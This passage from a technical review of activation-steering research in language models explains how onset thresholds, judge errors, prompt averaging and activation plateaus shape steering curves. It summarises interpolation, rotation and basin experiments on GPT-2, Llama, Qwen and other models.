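| 5 | 0.4% | 97% | 97% | 3.5 |

The probability of "happy" peaks a little above α = 3, then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. A researcher who scored only "happy" would see the behaviour appear and fade, and might mistake the shift to a stronger synonym for the start of breakdown.

The second theorem concerns the concept as a whole. The combined probability of the target tokens is

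$$P(\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{r + \nu(\alpha)}{2}\right)\right],$$

where *r* is the target's log-odds before steering and ν(α) is the amount that steering has added. Taimeskhanov and colleagues state the result for the average increase per token, which is the same curve shifted and rescaled. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. With *r* = −6 and ν(α) = 2α, the formula reproduces the probabilities in the opening example.

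In this model, the logits depend linearly on the steered vector. There is no plateau where a small push leaves them almost unchanged, and no boundary where the effect of a push suddenly grows. The S-shape comes entirely from the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, so an S-shaped response to steering is not evidence of a plateau.

In this model, even the log-odds can change nonlinearly with strength. The slope of ν at any strength is the average *M* among target tokens minus the average *M* among the rest, again weighted by current probability. The slope is always positive, so the target's probability never falls, but the slope can vary. In the joy example, the combined log-odds rise by 0.5 in the first step and by 3.0 in the last, because "ecstatic" replaces "happy" as the main target token. Their formula implies that the slope increases whenever *M* varies more among the target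 tokens than among the others, and decreases whenever it varies less.

### How well the theory fits real models

A transformer has many layers between the steered activation and the output, and it normalises the residual stream before producing logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, including models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered the models toward twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying, mathematics and sycophancy.

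The peak theorem was tested by plotting the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200, the far end of the range. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. At middle and late layers, the tokens usually matched the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, but the match was weaker at early layers. Selecting tokens at α = 200 limits the test because it leaves out those that peaked early and then disappeared. The plots confirm that peaks occur, but they don't show what share of the vocabulary has one.

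When steering was applied at the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate were generally those with extreme values of *M*, but this did not hold at intermediate layers. This is what one would expect if the linear model were a good approximation only near the output. Only the normalisation and the output matrix follow the final layer, whereas a middle layer is followed by many nonlinear blocks, which can raise the probability of tokens that the simple theory does not predict.

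To measure the concept as a whole, a judge model marked whether each sampled answer showed it. The curves were mostly S-shaped, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as only partially verified in the wider set of plots, "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. In some cases, punctuation became the most probable next token over part of the strength range, and the text degenerated before the concept was well established.

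The results support the general shape the theory predicts, but they cannot rule out plateaus. The judged probability would also stay low, rise and level off if activations had to cross a flat region before the behaviour changed. Under both explanations the probability rises from near 0 to near 1, so most of the evidence that could separate them is at low probabilities, which sampled answers measure poorly.

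### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

A change to the prompt can move the onset threshold by an amount that an additive rule predicts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) combined steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, followed by a new question. Each question asked whether the model would say a certain statement. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a general bias toward "yes" could not be mistaken for the persona.

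The researchers steered at a single layer with a difference-of-means vector. They tested 33 strengths from −10 to 10, with steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, and 25 different numbers of examples. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each paired with a random question. They took the probability of the persona's answer directly from the "yes" and "no" tokens, which removes sampling noise and the need for a judge.

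Their model says that steering and examples add up in log-odds. With *N* for the number of examples,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

The constant *b* is the log-odds with neither steering nor examples, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and δ describe the effect of the examples. With δ between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the equation in terms of Bayesian inference, in which the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some data equal its prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the data are under that hypothesis than under its rival. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. In their interpretation, examples supply evidence for the persona, while steering changes the prior.

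The term *a*α depends on the assumptions that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions and that a concept's log-odds depend linearly on the activation. Like the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, this model has no plateau.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to probabilities averaged over prompts, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. They tested the fit by tenfold cross-validation, fitting the model on nine tenths of the steering strengths, predicting the probabilities at the remaining tenth, and repeating until every strength had been held out once. For Llama, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of *r* = 0.98 across the five personas.

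The model also predicts a crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative:

$$N^*(\alpha) = \left(-\frac{a\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}.$$

With the opening example's values of *b* = −6 and *a* = 2, and with γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the unsteered model needs 36 examples to cross over. It needs 16 at α = 1, 4 at α = 2 and none at α = 3. Modest steering can therefore replace most of the examples otherwise needed for a persona. In the experiments, predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

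Bigelow and colleagues call the line of crossover points a phase boundary and warn that a small change in steering or context can suddenly change behaviour near it. But in their equation, the boundary is only the line where a smooth function passes 50 percent. Log-odds rise at the same rate per unit of steering on both sides, whereas at a plateau boundary the rate would change.

The additive rule holds over a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, it held at steering strengths from −3 to 3 for the three "dark" personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. With stronger steering, the probability drifted back toward 50 percent, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. The equation also fitted other tasks. The correlation was 0.96 when Llama learned swapped sentiment labels for financial news from the examples, and 0.87 for personality traits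 that the model already tended to show.

These correlations are weaker evidence about plateaus than they may seem, because much of the grid consists of combinations where the probability is close to 0 or 1, and many S-shaped functions would fit those well. The finely spaced strengths between −1 and 1 are more informative. Bigelow and colleagues describe the effect of steering there as approximately linear, so a wide flat region common to all prompts would have been hard to miss. They could have missed flat regions that differed from prompt to prompt, since the fit uses averages and, as they remark, describes averages better than the raw data.

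### Judges and cut-offs

A yes-or-no judge can make a gradual change in text look sudden. Suppose the average trait score of the answers rises linearly from 0 at α = 0, by 10 points per unit of α. Individual scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge marks an answer positive if its score exceeds 50. The positive rate is then 0.1 percent at α = 2, 2 percent at α = 3, 16 percent at α = 4, 50 percent at α = 5 and 84 percent at α = 6.

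Errors by the judge can also create a false flat stretch. Suppose the judge in the opening example wrongly marks 2 percent of ordinary answers as showing the target behaviour. At α = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the measured rates are then 2.2, 3.8, 14 and 51 percent instead of 0.25, 1.8, 12 and 50. In log-odds, the measured curve rises by 0.5, then 1.4, then 1.9, although the true curve rises by 2 at every step. False positives matter most where the behaviour is rare, so they flatten the part of the curve where a researcher would look for a plateau.

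Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced one odd curve to errors of this kind. When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from the judge counting answers with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Its original instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A stricter prompt, with examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count, removed most of the early rise. A careless reader of the first curve could have placed the onset threshold well below the strength at which evil text actually appeared.

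Three judge models that follow instructions well gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave unreliable ones. Agreement between judges is only partly reassuring, because capable judges given the same loose instructions can make the same mistake.

Researchers can keep more information by using a graded score. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy or sad a story was. They multiplied each possible rating by its probability and added the results, rather than recording only the number the model wrote. If the probability of a 7 rises from 10 to 20 percent while 3 remains the most likely answer, the written rating stays at 3 under greedy decoding, but the weighted score changes. The same calculation would work with a separate judge. It removes the rounding but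 does not correct the judge's misunderstandings. Taimeskhanov and colleagues expect weakly related words to receive some credit under continuous scores too.

### When early tokens decide the whole answer

Many behaviours depend on the first few words of an answer. If an answer that begins with "Sure" nearly always complies with a harmful request and one that begins with "Sorry" nearly always refuses, the rate of compliance is roughly the probability of "Sure". Under greedy decoding, a tiny increase in α replaces the entire answer at the point where the two words are equally probable. The old and new answers may have almost nothing in common, so the change looks like a jump inside the network, although one word has only become slightly more probable than the other.

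A small chance per token can also add up over a long answer. Suppose that an answer has 100 tokens, that the model slips into the target topic at each token with log-odds of −10 + 2α, and that it stays there once it has slipped. The table shows the chance of slipping at one token and at any point in the answer.

| α | Chance at each token | Answers that slip | Log-odds for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
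| 0 | 0.005% | 0.5% | −5.4 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 3.3% | −3.4 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 22% | −1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 12% | almost 100% | 12.7 |

At α = 3, the model is still unlikely to slip at any given token, but five in six answers end up on the target topic. The onset threshold also depends on the maximum answer length. With a maximum of 10 tokens instead of 100, only about 17 percent of answers would slip at the same strength.

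The log-odds for whole answers curve upward here, rising by about 2 per step at first and by 11 in the last step, even though the log-odds at each token follow a straight line. Feedback through the text, which may explain McKenzie and colleagues' bimodal scores, can therefore also produce a sharp transition in the rate of affected answers.

### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide sharp thresholds, just as averaging over latents can. Suppose each prompt has a perfectly sharp threshold, but the threshold differs between prompts. The average rate at each α is then the share of prompts whose threshold lies below α. If the thresholds follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution centred on 3 with a scale of 0.5, this share is 0.25 percent at α = 0, 1.8 percent at α = 1, 12 percent at α = 2 and 50 percent at α = 3, the same numbers as in the opening example.

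A population of prompts whose probabilities all jump can produce the same average as one whose probabilities all change smoothly. More data on the average rate cannot distinguish the two cases, so the researcher has to look at single prompts. The additive model's good fit to averaged probabilities therefore does not rule out plateaus in individual prompts.

Averaging over prompts can also create a plateau in the middle of the range, even when each prompt's log-odds rise linearly with α. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −2 + 2α and the other half −10 + 2α. The average probability climbs from 6 percent at α = 0 to 44 percent at α = 2, rises only to 56 percent at α = 4, and reaches 94 percent at α = 6. The rise slows in the middle because the first group's probability has nearly finished changing before the second group's has begun.

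Individual items may also respond differently from the average. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) examines how readily models read more into a word than it literally means, as when "some" suggests "not all". Steering at one fixed strength produced significantly more such readings in all four models tested, but the items' preferences before and after steering were only weakly correlated, and not significantly so in any model. The paper describes the shift as relatively homogeneous across items, but if every item's log-odds had moved by the same amount, the order of the items would have stayed the same. Either some items responded much more than others, which an additive model with a single slope would not capture, or measurement noise and scores near the maximum changed the order.

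One remedy is to estimate each prompt's threshold, shift the curves so that the thresholds line up, and then average them. This keeps sharp transitions sharp, though errors in the estimated thresholds still blur them somewhat. Another remedy is to average log-odds instead of probabilities. In the example with two groups of prompts, the average log-odds are −6 + 2α, a straight line with no flat middle.

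### Plotting log-odds against steering strength

The two explanations are easier to tell apart on a plot of the target's log-odds against α than on a plot of its probability. If the probability changes smoothly because the output depends linearly on the steered vector, the log-odds plot is a straight line from the first step. If activations sit on a plateau, the log-odds should barely change at small α, then curve upward when the activation reaches the plateau's edge. In the following comparison, both kinds of curve start at the same probability and reach 50 percent at the same α.

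| α | Straight line: log-odds | Straight line: probability | Plateau: log-odds | Plateau: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | −6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | −6 | 0.25% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | −6 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 6 | 99.8% |

At α = 1, the two cases are hard to tell apart from a small set of answers. With 20 samples, the most likely number of target answers is zero in both. With 384 samples, the number that Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew at each strength, a researcher could expect about seven target answers on the straight line and one on the plateau. Token probabilities show the difference directly, without sampling.

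Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a quantity of this kind on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each query they wrote a pair of answers, one that expressed the target concept and one that expressed its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same restaurant. They then computed the probability that the steered model gave to each complete answer. The preference log-odds are

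$$\log P(\text{answer with concept}) - \log P(\text{answer with opposite}).$$

The texts are fixed in advance, so early tokens cannot change the rest of the answer and no judge has to interpret it. Xu and colleagues also used the total probability of the pair to score separately whether the model could produce a valid answer, so a loss of coherence does not automatically count as a loss of preference. This relies on their assumption that preference and validity are independent for a given query.

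As the steering factor increased, preference log-odds at first rose approximately in a straight line, then changed trend, and finally levelled off. Scaling small trained changes to the model's weights, instead of adding a vector, produced a similar pattern. These curves are nearly linear at weak steering and flat at strong steering, the reverse of what a plateau around the original activation predicts. A wide plateau is therefore unlikely to explain a delayed onset for these models, layers and concepts, though a plateau narrower than the spacing of the tested strengths could still exist.

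The levelling-off can also occur without a plateau. A transformer's final normalisation limits how far a very large push can move the logits, so their differences must eventually stop growing. A researcher using the log-odds plot to test for plateaus should therefore focus on the range between zero and the onset threshold. The choice between α and angle matters less there, because log-odds that are constant over a range of α are also constant over the corresponding range of angles.

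The test is cleanest when it compares two single tokens at one position of one prompt. In the linear model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the log-odds between any two tokens follow an exactly straight line whose slope is the difference between their *M* values. The log-odds for a group of tokens can bend, as in the joy example. A researcher who finds such a bend can plot the group's members separately. If each member follows a straight line relative to a fixed comparison token, the bend comes from a change in which target token dominates. If the members' curves are flat and then bend together, a plateau becomes more plausible.

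The story experiments in *Stories in Space* are one candidate for a real flat stretch. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a single layer was ineffective when the vector came from a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the story ratings from activations. *Stories in Space* reports that later layers corrected the change. Steering at seven layers together overcame the problem, and difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer. If later layers cancel small changes but not larger ones, the log-odds should stay flat as strength increases and then start to change. A fine strength sweep with the probe vectors would show whether this happens.

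A straight line from zero is evidence against a plateau in the direction and prompt tested, or at least against one wider than the step between strengths. A flat stretch followed by an upward bend fits a plateau, if the measurement uses token probabilities and neither averaging nor a change of dominant token explains the shape.

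## Activation plateaus and their boundaries

Several language models have activation plateaus, regions where moving an activation changes the later layers only slightly. Such plateaus could delay the onset of a steering effect. Researchers found them by moving a single activation a measured distance and recording how much the later layers changed, mostly without steering toward any behaviour. The change grows quickly at the boundary, so a researcher has to decide how much change counts as leaving the plateau.

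Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a thesis proposal, makes this choice explicit. Let *f*(**x**) be the network's output when the activation is **x**, and let *r* be a chosen tolerance. The plateau of a real activation **a** is then the connected region around **a** in which

$$\|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{a})\| < r.$$

A larger tolerance *r* gives a larger plateau, so a plateau has no fixed size. Under this definition every activation has a plateau, even in an untrained network, because the output changes continuously and some small neighbourhood always stays within the tolerance. Evidence that plateaus reflect more than this continuity has to be comparative, for example by showing that the output changes less near real activations than near other points, or less at the start of a path than in the middle.

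The position of a boundary similarly depends on the choice of threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate an activation toward a chosen direction and record the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the change in a late layer exceeds a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once, because sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the largest response that both could reach. Like an onset threshold, a plateau-breaking angle exists even if the response rises linearly, so the angle alone does not show that there is a flat region.

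### The interpolation experiment

Most of what researchers know about boundaries comes from moving between two real activations. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) did this in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) likewise pairs "The house at the end of the street was very" with "The house at the end of the street was in".

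In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the two prompts produce identical activations everywhere except at the last token. The researcher records the last-token vectors, **a** and **b**, at an early layer and constructs a series of vectors between them. The researcher then runs the model on the first prompt once for each of these vectors, replacing the last-token activation with that vector. This replacement is called activation patching.

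Shinkle and Heimersheim move along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between **a** and **b**, the direction at a fraction *t* of the way is

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|} + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\frac{\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|},$$

and they scale the result so that its length changes evenly from that of **a** to that of **b**. A straight line would pass through shorter vectors. Halfway between two perpendicular activations of length 100, for instance, the length would be only 70.7.

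Suppose *A* and *B* are the outputs for the two original prompts and *x* is the output for a patched vector. The relative distance is

$$d = \frac{\|x - A\|}{\|x - A\| + \|x - B\|}.$$

The value *d* is 0 at *A* and 1 at *B*. If the output moved from *A* to *B* in a straight line at constant speed, *d* would equal *t*. Some pairs of prompts produce a curve close to the line *d* = *t*. For others, *d* stays near 0 over the first part of the path, rises steeply somewhere in the middle, and then stays near 1. The two flat parts are the plateaus, and the steep part is the boundary.

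A relative distance of 0.5 means only that the output is equally far from *A* and *B*. The output could be halfway between them or far from both, so if the middle of the path produced nonsense, this measure could make it look like a blend of two sensible predictions. Janiak and colleagues instead divide the distance from *A* by the distance between the two endpoints, which would give a value well above 1 for an output far from both.

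### Real and random starting points

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) compared different starting points in an early experiment on GPT-2 Small. They took 10-token passages of web text and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token. They then rotated this vector toward a random one, keeping its length constant. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

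The output barely changed until the vector had turned about 40 degrees away from a real activation, but it began to change immediately when the vector started at a random point instead. The random vectors had the same mean and covariance as real activations, so a simple mismatch in scale doesn't explain the difference. Directions drawn without matching the covariance affected the output much less and would have made a poor baseline.

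A 40-degree turn corresponds to a perpendicular push with a relative size of 0.84, about twice the strength at which Wang and colleagues saw misaligned answers from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible, since the models and layers differ and Wang and colleagues selected directions for their effect, but 40 degrees isn't a general minimum for steering.

The curve also starts flat partly because of the choice of measure. For a small change in the logits, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Reducing a small push to a tenth of its size would therefore reduce the KL divergence to about a hundredth, so the curve would start flat even in the linear model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) saw this effect in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They got a step-like KL curve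 even when they perturbed the final layer, just before the model computes its logits, where there are no later blocks to create a plateau.

Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison of real and random starting points is more robust than the shape of either curve, because they applied the same measure to both. They also report the effect when they measure distances between late-layer activations. Heimersheim cautions, however, that the results may just mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

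Giglemiani and colleagues used distance in the last layer as their main measure and found that the curve first rose in a straight line, with a slope that varied from case to case, and then rose steeply. If log-odds behave the same way, a plateau would make the early part of a steering sweep shallow rather than flat. A researcher would then need to look for a change in slope as well as for a stretch with no effect.

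### Activations built from SAE latents

A random vector differs from a real activation in many ways, so Giglemiani and colleagues also tried more realistic substitutes. If an SAE's active latents captured everything that matters about an activation, a new activation built from suitable latents should also have a plateau around it.

They built these synthetic activations for GPT-2 Small in two main ways. The simpler method replaced each active latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, at the same strength. In the second, they also tried to reproduce the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then pushed each activation toward a random vector in steps of 0.5, up to a total distance of 50, and recorded when the last layer had changed by more than 20 units. Real activations were typically about 56 units long. They ran 1,000 perturbations for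 each kind of starting point.

Real activations tolerated the largest perturbations. The synthetic activations that reproduced the angles tolerated about as much as random vectors, and the simpler synthetic ones tolerated the least. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction explained little of the gap. Plateaus therefore seem to depend on which combinations of latents the model actually produces, and not just on how many latents are active or how strong they are. The angle-matching method controlled only the angles to the strongest latent and matched the full set of angles imperfectly, so a better method might still produce a plateau.

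### Effects of training and model size

Janiak and colleagues looked for plateaus, which they call stable regions, in five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books, interpolated linearly between each pair's activations after the first layer, and measured the final layer at 50 points. Before training, the resulting curves were nearly straight. They became steeper as training progressed, and larger models had sharper transitions. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

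These average curves could become steeper because the model develops more regions or because existing boundaries narrow. To separate the two effects, Janiak and colleagues mapped the output over flat slices through three real activations in OLMo-7B, colouring each point by its similarity to the three original outputs. The colours blended smoothly in the untrained model, while later checkpoints showed solid patches with increasingly sharp edges. In some slices a patch also appeared to split in two, so both processes may contribute.

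When the prompts are unrelated, the output at the far end of the path is not what the model would produce for the second prompt, because the experiment patches in only the second prompt's last-token activation and all earlier positions keep the first prompt's text. The two outputs match when the prompts differ only in the last token, as in the "very" and "in" example.

Stable regions are also much larger than polytopes. In a network whose hidden units are either on or off, a polytope is a region of input space in which no unit changes state and the network acts as a linear function. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had a different sign at the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates differed, although the output usually made only one large jump. The path must cross even more polytope boundaries than this, because the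 count leaves out all other layers and any gate that switched and switched back.

Plateaus may not appear in every model or with every method. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who rotate activations, report plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. The layer also affects how sharp the boundaries are. In Qwen2-1.5B, patching after layer 7 gave smoother curves than patching after layer 1, though a clear jump remained near the middle of the curve. Many steering studies intervene around the middle of the network, so their sweeps may show less sharp boundaries than those seen from early layers.

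### How layers sharpen a boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the relative distance at every layer after the patch and found that each successive layer slightly flattened the plateaus and steepened the boundary. The pattern was also sharper when they patched earlier and kept the recording layer fixed. When they fixed the number of layers between patching and recording, the effect appeared at all depths, but earlier layers contributed more.

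Small effects could accumulate across layers. Suppose, for example, that every layer changes the relative distance from *d* to 3*d*² − 2*d*³. This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves all other values between 0 and 1 slightly toward the nearer end.

| Starting distance | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
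| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The slope at the midpoint grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, reaching 7.6 after five layers. Together, the layers produce a sharp threshold that no single layer has. A steering vector added early in the network would pass through more of these layers than one added late.

Either kind of block in a transformer could produce these plateaus. An attention block uses a softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token receives. A token's weight stays near 0 while its score is far below the others and near 1 while its score is far above them. Moving an activation could therefore leave the weights nearly unchanged for a while and then shift them quickly. A feed-forward block (multilayer perceptron, or MLP) has hidden units that pass on almost nothing for clearly negative inputs and nearly the full value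 for clearly positive ones.

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested whether the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks were responsible for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large by freezing one kind of block at a time. They replaced its output at every layer with the average over all points on the path, so it stayed constant as the activation moved. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect on the curves, while freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely.

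This result may not fully carry over to steering. The experiment changes only the last token, so attention still reads the same information from all earlier tokens. Steering at every position also changes that information, which gives attention more chance to contribute.

Another possible source is LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the activation before each block. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. LayerNorm is therefore not essential, but it could still play a part in ordinary models. The modified model started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and was trained further after the removal, so other components could have taken over LayerNorm's role. In the ordinary model, activations get shorter near the boundary, so a change of fixed size becomes larger after rescaling.

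The researchers then measured the sensitivity of the feed-forward blocks directly. A block's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each of its outputs changes with each of its inputs. The Jacobian's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the block's overall sensitivity. Along a path with plateaus, the norm peaked where the downstream activations changed fastest. The peaks became narrower in deeper layers, though partly because earlier layers had already pulled most of the points away from the boundary. The norm also combines all input directions, including many in which the activation isn't moving.

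They also counted how many hidden units crossed zero at each step, relative to the distance covered. This rate rose moderately at the boundary and nowhere else, and it did not rise for a pair of prompts without plateaus. Together with the gate counts from Qwen2, this suggests that units switch all along the path but more densely at the boundary. A boundary would then be the combined effect of many units across many layers rather than of a single unit. The published curves come from example pairs in one model, so it is unclear whether the details generalize.

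### What a semantic boundary would be

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions match differences in meaning. Their first evidence comes from Qwen2-0.5B, where three pairs of prompts they call similar gave nearly straight curves and three pairs they call dissimilar gave plateaus. In one similar pair, a cloud of "mist" rises from an old book in one prompt and a cloud of "dust" in the other.

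The labels don't follow meaning very closely. One dissimilar pair ends in "call her" and "call him", which mean nearly the same thing apart from gender, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. The endings "pages of" and "pages in" count as similar. The expected next word seems to separate the dissimilar pairs better than meaning does.

A larger comparison in the same study suggests that the boundaries depend on the last token itself. The researchers sorted prompt pairs by the steepest slope on their curves, where a perfectly even change has a slope of 1. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. Janiak and colleagues think this supports a link with meaning. But one low-slope pair consists of a passage about someone striking up a tune and another about selling furniture,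 which have little in common except that both end in "the". After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still contains mostly information about that token. Two prompts ending in "the" would then start close together, with little room for a boundary between them.

A difference in predicted tokens across a boundary is also weak evidence that the boundary marks a concept. If the outputs at the two ends differ and most of the change happens in one jump, the predictions will usually differ across that jump, whatever caused it. A semantic boundary would separate activations that carry a particular concept from those that do not, and it would appear at a similar place along the same direction in many prompts on different subjects.

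Studies of image classifiers make such boundaries plausible. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a network stretches small areas of its input space. Training increased the stretching along the lines where the predicted class changes, in simple two-dimensional tasks and in networks that recognise digits or photographed objects. Stretching also emerged in a network trained without labels. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that networks late in training have many more linear regions near the decision boundary than away from it.

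A language model is also a classifier, with tokens as its classes (Qwen2 has 151,936). If it behaves like an image classifier, it should have boundaries between contexts with different next tokens. A concept such as refusal or politeness affects many tokens at once, so it might have its own boundary. Alternatively, its apparent boundary might be a collection of token boundaries whose positions vary with the prompt.

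*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) conjectures that a model's layers draw related prompts toward a common set of states, somewhat like a region for each concept. Prompts about the same world, such as *The Lord of the Rings* or the Python programming language, formed clusters in the model's activations even though they shared almost no keywords. Clusters alone do not establish boundaries, because the output could still change evenly from one cluster to another.

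The best evidence for boundaries tied to concepts comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who rotated activations and measured how far the output of a group of layers moved per degree. They looked for basins, which resemble plateaus but are defined relative to their surroundings, as ranges of angles where the output moves more slowly than on either side. In Llama 3.1 8B, they rotated activations from English, Chinese and Greek encyclopedia articles along the directions that separate the three languages. In every example they show, the activations fell into three basins, one for each language. As they moved activations along the English-to-Chinese direction, the model's most probable token was usually English in one basin and Chinese in the other.

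Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to set a separate strength for each activation when steering toward Chinese. They chose the strength that would bring the activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, which worked better than any fixed strength. That point was often not the best target, though, since choosing the best strength for each activation by trial lowered the share of non-Chinese top choices on general web text from 6.6 to 3.9 percent.

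A language is an unusually favourable case because it determines the next token's script, and refusal is a harder test. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues mapped the activations at each token of two responses, an answer to a harmless question and a refusal to a harmful one. Many of the maps showed two basins along the refusal direction, with the answer's activations in one and the refusal's in the other. When they moved only the first token of the harmless answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. This is closer to a concept boundary than a difference in one predicted token is. But the maps cover only one harmless and one harmful question, and some tokens showed no second basin.

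### High sensitivity as a sign of leaving the training data

A boundary might instead mark the point where an activation stops resembling anything from training. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) traced ellipses through the input space of handwritten-digit classifiers. Some ellipses passed through three training images of different digits, some through three of the same digit, and some through none. The networks were much less sensitive near the training images than away from them. Between the images, the path runs through blends of digits that don't look like any real digit.

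Part of this contrast comes from how Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity. Their Jacobian describes changes in class probabilities, which hardly change when a network is very confident. With two classes, a probability *p* changes with the log-odds at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. A network that classifies its training images confidently will therefore look stable around them. Their second measure, the number of times hidden units switch along the path, avoids this problem and showed the same pattern.

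In language models, this explanation can account for much of the evidence for semantic boundaries. The middle of a path between "very" and "in" is an activation that no ordinary prompt would produce, so it could be sensitive for that reason alone. Pairs such as "mist" and "dust" probably start closer together, and the path between them would leave the usual range less. Heimersheim and Mendel's plateaus also end when they push an activation toward a random vector, which represents no particular concept. The model's prediction can change along that path too, because some token is always the most probable.

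Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that ordinary activations may lie on a thin, curved surface within the much larger activation space, and that the layers may move activations slightly off this surface back onto it. This would produce plateaus even without boundaries between concepts. They also suggest that plateaus may simply reflect general robustness that the network learns in training.

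Another result from Finlayson and colleagues conflicts with a simple version of this account, in which every unusual activation is highly sensitive. They compared pairs of real activations with pairs of synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. Between two real activations, the speed usually rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. The synthetic activations also lay in slow regions, but both members of a pair usually lay in the same one, with no barrier between them. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model.

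Unusual activations are therefore not always sensitive, and a path through them does not always cross a barrier. This seems to disagree with the immediate response that Heimersheim and Mendel saw around random vectors, but the models and measures differ. The response inside a basin only has to be slower than in its surroundings. The barriers are evidence that these models separate individual real activations from one another. They do not show that a barrier corresponds to a concept, because the pairs were random.

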